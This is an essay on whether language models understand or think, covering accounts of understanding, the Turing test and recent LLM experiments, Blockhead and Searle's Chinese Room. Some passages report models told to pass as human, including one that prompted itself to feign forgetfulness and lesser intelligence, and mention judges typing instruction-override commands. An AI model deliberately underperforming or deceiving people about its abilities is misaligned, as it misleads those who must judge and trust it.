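# Whether machines understand or think, and how human and machine readings of a task come apart

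## What is being asked, and the systems it is asked about

The question of whether a machine could think is older than the computer. In his *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes allowed that someone might build a machine that utters words, but he could not conceive of one that could give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with that passage because software now seems to do what Descartes ruled out. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree, often sharply, about whether these systems understand anything. The question also matters in practice, because people give machines real work, and things sometimes go wrong when a person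 and a machine interpret the same words, picture or situation differently.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing patient and has to decide how far to trust its diagnosis. They also describe a suitable patient, a 32-year-old woman who is thirty weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Suppose the model diagnoses preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. What does the doctor need to know about the model before she acts on that diagnosis?

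### Four questions that people run together

Whether a model behaves intelligently is a question about its output, and watching what it produces can go some way towards settling it. Whether it thinks is a question about the process behind the output, for instance whether anything like weighing one diagnosis against another took place. Whether it understands is a question about its relation to a particular subject, so the answer can be yes for preeclampsia and no for tax law. Whether it is conscious is a question about experience, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system.

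Some thinkers deliberately link intelligence, understanding and consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose reasoned that intelligence in the ordinary sense requires understanding, and that understanding requires some awareness. He said this in a debate with the philosopher Emanuele Severino, quoted by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi in *Understanding without Consciousness*. If he is right, nothing unconscious is intelligent, however well it performs. John Searle reached a similar view of understanding through his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese questions from a rulebook without knowing Chinese. Alan Turing, by contrast, proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation. He observed that anyone who demands proof of inner experience cannot credit other people with thought either. *Understanding without Consciousness* sides with Turing and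 argues that a system can operate on meanings without experiencing them.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from experiential understanding, which is the embodied, human kind. Lin credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains and with no experiential understanding. The doctor can probably do without the experiential kind, since she wants a diagnosis that is right for reasons that will hold up. But consciousness would matter to her if Penrose and Searle were correct that functional understanding without it is only an imitation, and if that imitation also failed in cases where real understanding would not. Penrose's chain of definitions does not establish the second condition.

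### What understanding might consist in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) calls the concept "protean", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists five accounts of what "grasping" a subject means. They share the view that understanding is more than having true information. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the stock example of a child who knows that faulty wiring caused a fire because someone told her, but cannot explain how wiring does that. Understanding also comes in degrees, and the standard depends on the setting. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around understands the orbit well enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. As a working definition, understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, good enough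 to handle new cases, though accounts differ on what else it requires.

On ability accounts, understanding preeclampsia is nothing more than being able to recognise it, explain it, predict its course and distinguish it from conditions it could be mistaken for. The evidence of understanding is success at all of these tasks with patients who differ from the familiar ones.

Other philosophers want something inside the system to explain its success. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to its subject in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. Here the evidence would be an internal state that represents the disease, and a demonstration that altering this state changes the diagnosis. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall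 short of the scientific ideal, partly because what they learn unifies its subject only weakly. *Beyond World Models* (2025), however, uses case studies to argue that having a world model, an internal representation of how a domain is laid out and changes, does not amount to human-level understanding.

The causal account is the oldest. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces it back at least to Aristotle. On this account, a person who knows that an eclipse occurred understands why it occurred when she learns its cause. Modern versions also require a grasp of what would happen if things were different. The doctor would look for correct answers to questions such as what a drug that lowers blood pressure would change in this patient and what it would not.

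On the unification view, someone who has brought many cases under one rule understands them better than someone who has stored each case separately. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) develops this view by defining understanding as having a compressed mental model that predicts new data, and deeper understanding as having a more compressed and accurate one. The most direct evidence of understanding is correctly predicting cases the system has not encountered. A concise explanation from principles is also evidence, but explaining is a separate act, an attempt to pass one's model on to someone else. This distinction matters for language models because their training text is full of ready-made explanations.

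The last view, that understanding requires conscious experience, is the hardest to test. Turing's worry applies to it directly, and no test the doctor could do at the bedside would count as evidence either way.

A system can count as understanding on some of these accounts and not on others. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, therefore treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and want anyone who makes a claim about it to specify the relation, the system and the target. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that a machine may understand on an ability account, because it succeeds on the tests, but not on a model-based account, because its internal representations are poor. Two experts may agree on every fact about the doctor's software and still disagree about whether it understands, because they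 hold different accounts of understanding.

### How language models and agents work

Engineers begin by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. At the end the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far:

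P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. This pretraining, repeated over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on example requests with good responses, and on human rankings of its answers. Many also train it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This later training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so Lin warns against picturing it as a removable filter over a neutral core.

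During ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. The system uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Depending on the settings, it either picks the most likely token or draws one partly at random. With random draws, the doctor could ask the same question twice and get differently worded answers, perhaps even different diagnoses.

An agent is a language model connected to tools. Surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, such as a database search or a change to a file, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input for the next step. This loop greatly affects what the system can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, a model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The loop also adds risk, because an agent can act on a mistaken interpretation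 of a task before anyone has read its answer.

Saying that a language model "only predicts the next token" does not settle whether it understands, though people often treat it as if it does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the model's later training, which has other goals, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann compare the training of language models to evolution. Evolution's objectives are as simple as survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

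The comparison removes a bad argument against machine understanding but doesn't supply a good argument for it. Training rewards whatever gets the next token right. Someone completing a case report on the pregnant patient could get it right by tracking the disease, or by tracking which words tend to appear near "30 weeks" and "162/98". When both methods produce the same word, the training objective doesn't favour either. Sceptics also can't argue that the model only looks up stored replies, because, as Millière and Buckner note, these systems memorise some passages verbatim but also produce text that is absent from their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models do well on inputs similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on less similar ones. Settling that claim takes experiments on trained systems.

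### Performance, shortcuts and mismatch

To interpret those experiments, we need cognitive science's distinction between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A system can score well without the competence, perhaps because the test questions were in its training data, or because it uses a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in training or on a test without depending on what the task is about. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The model did so reliably, but its verdicts depended partly on the names of actors that happened to go with good or bad reviews in the data. When the researchers swapped in a name with the opposite association, the verdict often flipped.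 A diagnostic model could similarly rely on the phrasing that doctors use once they already suspect preeclampsia.

A system may also have the competence but fail the test for an unrelated reason, such as having to answer without working through intermediate steps.

A mismatch occurs when a machine behaves as if a task or situation were different from what a person takes it to be. The term does not imply that the machine has a mind. Suppose the doctor asks for "the main possibilities", meaning the conditions she must not miss, and the model lists conditions from most to least common. The list may be wrong for her purpose even if every item is medically correct. Mismatches can come from shortcuts, ambiguous instructions, or a person's mistaken idea of what the machine is doing.

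### Can the question be avoided?

Queloz and Beckmann sort the debate into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers", among whom they include Piantadosi and Hill as well as Cappelen and Dever, freely apply words like "understand" to models. "Deflationists", including Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender and Gary Marcus, think we should talk about statistics and pattern-matching instead. "Indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. People act on this last view more often than they defend it in print. Queloz and Beckmann oppose all three camps, and their labels oversimplify some members' views. Lin points out that "stochastic parrots", the best-known deflationist phrase, began as shorthand for a wider critique of scale, data and social harm, in which the claim about meaning was one part.

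Queloz and Beckmann answer the last two camps with what they call the reintroduction argument. The doctor has to work out which outputs she can trust. A mathematical description of the network does not help, because it is equally true of a brilliant diagnosis and a ludicrous one. Calling the process "pattern-matching" does not help either, unless she separates matching that follows the causes and symptoms of the disease from matching that follows surface wording, which is close to the old contrast between understanding and parroting. A benchmark score is not enough, because a model can reach 95 per cent with the help of shortcuts. Nor can she rely on the model's record on similar patients, because which patients are similar depends on what this patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out. So she must ask whether the process that produced the answer responds to what makes a difference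 to the disease, and whether it holds up under irrelevant changes. Each such question, they argue, restates some philosopher's account of understanding, so she is still using the concept under another name.

This argument is stronger for rare cases than for common ones against someone who wants to stay with reliability data. Doctors rely on many tests and drugs because of their measured results, sometimes with little idea of why they work. The pregnant woman's presentation is close to a textbook one, so a hospital could collect hundreds of similar cases and count how often the model was right. Similar cases are harder to choose when the patient is unusual, though that is also when the doctor is most likely to consult the model.

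Outcome data can also reveal things that inspection of the model would miss. Lin reports a 2024 randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone, since superseded, beat doctors using conventional resources by 16 percentage points on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points above that control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. A follow-up trial used the same cases but had doctor and model each make an independent assessment before the model drafted a synthesis. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. No account of what GPT-4 understood would have predicted how much the procedure mattered. The same figures are a reason not to rely naively on scores, since the model's own result was a poor guide to what doctors would achieve with it. A doctor also cannot tell from an average over test cases whether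 to believe a particular answer.

The statistician can make a stronger case by collecting better statistics. One test is to change the patient's name and the order of her symptoms and see whether the diagnosis stays the same. Another is to make her blood pressure normal and see whether the diagnosis changes. The results are still counts of outputs, described without cognitive vocabulary. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that whoever chose those changes did so because they preserve or break the structure of the disease, and so has already begun testing for understanding. That seems right, but it reintroduces an ability account of understanding, the least demanding one on offer. It does not show that the doctor needs to look inside the network, which she has no means of doing during a consultation anyway. Queloz and Beckmann's own proposal, which bases trust on sound internal procedures, also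 requires a frequency, because somebody has to establish how reliably those procedures determine the answer.

The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a single score is too coarse and that users need to distinguish answers that depend on the subject from answers that depend on its incidental features. No argument about vocabulary can settle which kind of answer a given model gives. A deflationist could also accept and use the distinction but still withhold the word "understanding" because she thinks it requires experience. The reintroduction argument gives her little reason to change her mind, since it starts from what the doctor needs to know, and the doctor's decision may never depend on whether the model experiences anything.

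## Conversation as a test of thinking

In 1637 Descartes proposed open-ended conversation as a way to tell people from machines. He accepted that a machine might cry out when touched in one place and ask what someone wants when touched in another, but he thought each response needed its own arrangement of parts. Human reason, he argued, can cope with any situation, and it is practically impossible to fit enough arrangements into one machine to match it. He therefore doubted that a machine could answer sensibly whatever people said to it. His argument is partly about engineering, and it fails if a machine can produce sensible replies without a separate arrangement for each one.

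### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made the same kind of conversation into a test that a machine might pass. He raised the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it almost at once, because answering it from the common use of "machine" and "think" would mean settling it by opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

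Typing hides the voice and the body, and the questions can be about anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets an answer that is off by 100. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he says later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since accuracy would give it away. He also admits that the game puts a machine that thinks differently from humans at a disadvantage. Since such a machine could think and still fail, failure shows little, and the claim worth debating is that success is strong evidence of thinking.

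Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a computer with 10⁹ binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this forecast was separate from the test's criterion, which was the comparison with the game played by a man and a woman. People nonetheless often treat the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark.

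Much of the paper answers objections, including one based on the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's claim in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that this standard would rule out other people too. He also pointed to the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. If understanding is an ability, this exchange tests it, because each question takes the subject in a new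 direction. It differs from a test of passing for human, although Turing treats it as the same game with one player left out.

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from a set of instructions. He gave a better answer at the end of the paper, where he suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Language models fit that description well, since engineers choose the training procedure but nobody writes the weights. A critic can still say that everything in the model came from people. Turing thought the same might be true of a person's original work, which could have grown out of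 what that person was taught.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy noted in 1956 that one could, in principle, give a machine a stored response to every possible input. Such a machine would pass Turing's test without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block worked out how it would run.

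Programmers first list every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has finitely many words and only so many can be typed in that time. They keep only the sequences that read as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense throughout, perhaps answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. These sequences include a sensible reply to anything the judge could type. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored sequences that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the sequences that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

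Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the wit in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns the trick stops thinking he is a genius, even though his moves are just as good. Block argues that our ordinary idea of intelligence therefore already depends partly on how behaviour is produced.

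How big would the table have to be for a five-minute talk? Block starts from an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes (arbitrarily, as he says) that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences an hour. Five minutes at that pace is about eight sentences, four from each side, so the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)⁸ = 10¹²⁰

Block notes that a branching tree with one stored reply to each thing the judge might say saves a great deal of space. Only the judge's four remarks then multiply:

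(10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰

Storing that many replies at one atom each would take the atoms of roughly a thousand Suns. Real remarks are shorter and more predictable than this, so suppose the judge has only a million things to say at each turn. The tree still needs 10²⁴ replies for five minutes of conversation and 10³⁰⁰ for an hour.

None of this affects Block's argument, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could ever build it. I think his chess player alone is enough to show that behaviour does not logically entail intelligence.

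Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without entailing it, just as a fever is a good reason to look for an infection without proving there is one. The strength of the evidence depends on how often things that talk sensibly actually lack intelligence, and a table of replies that nobody can build adds no such cases. If anything, this helps Turing's case, because a machine of ordinary size that could converse sensibly about anything would have to be doing something other than retrieving replies.

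Language models compute each reply afresh, token by token, rather than searching a list of stored conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which researchers have put through Turing's test, has 405 billion weights. Even the reduced five-minute tree would need more than two trillion stored replies for every weight.

That rules out Blockhead, but not machines that need less storage. Block suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might pass with a small number of stored conversation trees and a bag of tricks. Such a machine could actually exist, which makes it a more serious problem for the test than the full table.

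### What happened when people ran the test

The bag of tricks Block had in mind was ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA searches the user's remarks for key words from a ranked list. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so a remark that contains both gets a stock reply about fathers. ELIZA also changes "you" to "I" and repeats the user's sentence as a question. When nothing matches, it returns to something the user said earlier or uses a stock line. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private, though people who set out to test the program were rarely fooled for long.

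*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports experiments on four systems, including ELIZA, with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. In some games they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

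| System | Persona | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | n/a | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human more often than the real people it was compared with. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, although it can do many things ELIZA can't. Judges identified ELIZA correctly only 77 per cent of the time, seven points above the 70 per cent Turing forecast for the year 2000.

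The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score with no change to the model's weights. The model may already have had the ability, and the bare instruction did not bring it out, which would be a gap between competence and performance. Or the researchers may have supplied part of the performance, because they knew what judges expect a person to sound like. Both are probably true to some extent. When the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026, Jones gave the prompt much of the credit. He said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that, with the right prompt, models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people.

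In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked the model to write its own prompt, to try to remove the researcher's influence on it. They ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for ChatGPT 5.2 because Finnish is scarcer in training data and its spoken form differs markedly from the written one. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance, which makes the result more credible, but 36 games are too few to rule out a true success rate of about two in three for the judges. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed answer length as a possible clue.

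### What the judges went by

Judges in the experiments by Jones and Bergen mostly made small talk, asking about the other party's day, opinions or feelings. They explained their verdicts more often by style and the flow of the conversation than by knowledge or reasoning. The judges who did best said something bizarre or typed commands that people use to make a chatbot abandon its instructions. These are good ways to identify a chatbot, but they have little to do with whether it thinks.

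In Finland, the judges' favourite clues misled them. Segersven and Henttonen found 23 exchanges in which a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The judge was right in 2 of them and wrong in 15. One judge mistook the model for the human because it had left out a comma and used a slangy verb form. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better, though the judges used them less. The judges were good at recognising everyday Finnish, but they were wrong about what a machine could write.

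Judges who know the subject or the person well can set a harder test. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, the model handled climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work on models that imitate a particular person using a decade of private messages, which did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. Their own system tried to pass as one of the researchers with that person's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that could be due to guessing. The rules also barred the obvious questions about shared memories, which were the most likely to expose the system.

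### What a pass measures

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, and of whether it can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That description seems right if it also states who the other party was, how long they talked and what the system had been told to do. Passing as a person is a real ability, with consequences for fraud as much as for customer service. ELIZA never came close to an even score, so the models that did come close have some ability that keyword tricks lack. The experiments don't show how much of that ability is understanding, because hardly any judges tested for it.

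The instructions that help a model pass as human can even hide what it understands. In the study by Segersven and Henttonen, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote itself a prompt with instructions not to try to seem intelligent or helpful, to forget details now and then, and to avoid understanding everything too quickly. Turing anticipated this when he had his machine get its sums wrong. A doctor with a pregnant patient in severe pain would not want a model to behave this way. She would do better to use the viva and ask the model why it suspects preeclampsia rather than gallstones. A model that nobody would mistake for a person could do well in that examination, though a good result means little unless some of the questions were absent from its training data.

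## Arguments that no program can understand

If a machine did well in the doctor's viva, on questions it had never met before, Turing would have taken that as good evidence of understanding. Block's Blockhead is a counterexample, but it is one unusual kind of program, which talks sensibly by looking up its replies. The philosopher John Searle argued much more broadly that no program of any kind gives a machine understanding merely by running, however good the machine's answers are.

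### The room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was answering researchers who thought that computers could already understand stories. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story he uses to illustrate it, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle argued against "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to "weak AI", his term for using programs like this to study the mind.

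Searle tests the thesis by imagining that he is the computer. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first, and then a third, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and to a reader outside, his answers in the two languages look equally good. But Searle knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about. He concludes that running the program has not taught him Chinese, and that a computer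 running it has nothing he lacks.

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument as premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about the last election is about that election.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Having the symbols and the rules does not guarantee knowing what they mean.
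4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise, but he also calls that premise true by definition "at one level" and, later in the article, a logical truth. If it is a logical truth, the room only illustrates it. If the premise instead needs the room's support, the argument depends on whether Searle is justified in saying that nothing in the room understands.

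The first premise also has a problem, because a program lying on a shelf is formal and does nothing, whereas a computer running it is a physical machine in which events cause other events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* includes a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle answers that strong AI itself treats the hardware as irrelevant, so its defenders cannot appeal to hardware. But they can appeal to the pattern of causes that a program imposes on whatever hardware runs it, since they already thought that pattern was what mattered.

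### The replies, one at a time

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument accepts that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rulebook, symbols and scratch paper does. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook and does every calculation in his head. The man then contains the entire system but still doesn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger", so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands too.

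Even if Searle memorised the rules, his failure to understand Chinese would not show that the system fails to understand it, because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though most fielders could not solve one on paper. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies will not give Searle's height or breakfast, since his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance is no evidence against that understanding. Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's rule-following could create an understanding that never touches the person's own consciousness.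 He may be right, but implausibility falls short of the refutation Searle promised. The critics have the stronger logic here, but they have not shown that the system understands. Searle is right that they cannot infer understanding from the quality of its answers without assuming what is in dispute.

Other critics agree with Searle about a computer cut off from the world, but argue that if it sat inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still learns no Chinese. He also points out, correctly, that the robot reply gives up the claim that understanding is nothing more than manipulating symbols, though this hardly matters to anyone who wants to build the robot.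 Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, which leaves open that other links might be the right kind. Searle can therefore still hold that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but the robot reply blocks the stronger conclusion that a programmed machine could never understand. How symbols might get their meaning from things is the symbol-grounding problem, which is separate from his argument.

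In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man operating water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection stands for a synapse, and Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states.

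Searle's water-pipe answer is his least convincing. In the original story he could report that he didn't understand. Here he relies on the feeling that pipes can't understand, but a visitor to a greatly enlarged brain would see only cells releasing chemicals and might feel the same about them. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's neurons, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view she would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept that consequence, but the water-pipe example gives no one else a reason to accept it.

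The last reply is that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, so we should judge machines the same way. Searle says this confuses how he knows that people have mental states with what he is attributing to them. He is right, for the same reason that Blockhead refutes a behavioural definition of intelligence. He admits that he would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, until he learned that it ran on a formal program. With dogs and apes, he relies on their behaviour and on their being made of similar stuff to us. He can't rely on similar stuff when judging a fluent Martian with different chemistry. He allows that Martians might understand and calls the question empirical, but he doesn't explain how anyone would investigate it, so his account gives us no test for unfamiliar cases.

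### The causal powers of brains

Searle thought machines could obviously think, since brains are machines, though people often take him to have argued the opposite. In his view understanding is a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis, and brains produce it through their particular chemistry. For example, he wrote that some kinds of thirst arise when the peptide angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire. He thought another material might also produce a mind, and wrote that whether silicon could was "up for grabs". But the material would need causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's, and it could not get them just by running a program. He saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand, since nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to make them wet or a simulated stomach to digest pizza.

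Those examples suit Searle's argument because rain and digestion are physical processes with physical products. But if a program simulates a chess player well enough, its moves win real games, and most people would say that it plays chess. Searle would disagree, since he thought that an adding machine doesn't literally add and that we add by using it. The comparison with rain therefore can't settle whether programs understand unless someone first shows that understanding is more like rain than like chess.

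Searle also compares the brain to a petrol engine. An electric engine must have at least an equivalent power output to move a car as fast. This analogy works against him, because power output measures what an engine does, whatever its chemistry. If the relevant power of a brain is the power to draw the right conclusion about a hamburger from a story, silicon might have it because of how it is organised. Searle needs the relevant power to be something else, but he identifies it only as the power to produce mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden objected that psychologists care about the information the brain's chemistry carries, not the biochemistry as such. Searle's case against strong AI could survive without his biological theory, but he would then have no account of what the computer is missing.

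### Size and speed

In the first commentaries on the Chinese room argument, in 1980, Ned Block objected that it depends on an intuition that certain things don't think, and that we sometimes have to give up intuitions. Daniel Dennett called the thought experiment an "intuition pump". They worried partly that a man with a rulebook poorly represents any program that could really converse.

One model that people have put through Turing's test has 405 billion weights. For each token, such a network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 810 billion steps. A person who did one step a second without sleeping would need about 26,000 years to produce a single token. Readers who picture Searle shuffling cards in a room are picturing a far smaller computation, and it isn't clear that they could picture one this large.

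Paul and Patricia Churchland offered a parallel. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because he waves it far too slowly to produce visible light. Searle replied that physics explains light causally, whereas symbols as such have no causal powers beyond triggering the next step of the program. He added that nothing in the symbols fixes what they mean. One person could read them as chess moves while another reads the same symbols as stock market predictions.

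Dennett went further and argued that speed is essential to intelligence, since an animal that thinks too slowly gets eaten. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The objection from size is stronger, because our confidence that nothing in the room understands comes from imagining a small program. Size alone doesn't make a program understand, so the objection weakens the support for Searle's third premise but is not evidence that the premise is false.

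### What trained networks change

Programmers write the rules in Searle's room, but no engineer decided which of a language model's numbers should stand for stripes or venom. This is a problem for Searle's remark that the meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is solely in the minds of its programmers and users. It also bears on a related argument by Fred Dretske, who denied that most machines have beliefs because he thought a state has real content only if it has the right history, through natural selection or learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, his account would apparently allow real content in an artificial system that got its history by learning.

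Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that language models refute the Chinese Room argument. He asks readers to imagine a graph that scores animals for deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). During training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". The man in Searle's room has no such map, only rules for turning one string of shapes into another. Wright concludes that the model has semantics, while the room has only syntax. He answers the objection that the map relates words only to other words by noting that some models can also recognise an apple through a phone's camera and suggest desserts to make with it. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi make a similar distinction. They agree with Searle that his original room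 doesn't understand, because its primitive rulebook contains no model of what the language means.

Both arguments assume too simple a rulebook. Searle allowed the man any formal program, and a book that matched a native speaker could not be a simple list of replies because, like Blockhead, such a list would need too much storage. If the room held a language model's weights instead, the man could do the arithmetic, write down thousands of numbers for the Chinese word for "tiger", and still not know that it names an animal. A camera would only give him more numbers. Searle made much the same reply to the neural networks of 1990. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one part of the network, and none of them understands Chinese. One man could also do in sequence everything the gym does in parallel. Learned computation is still formal, so if the third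 premise is true, training makes no difference.

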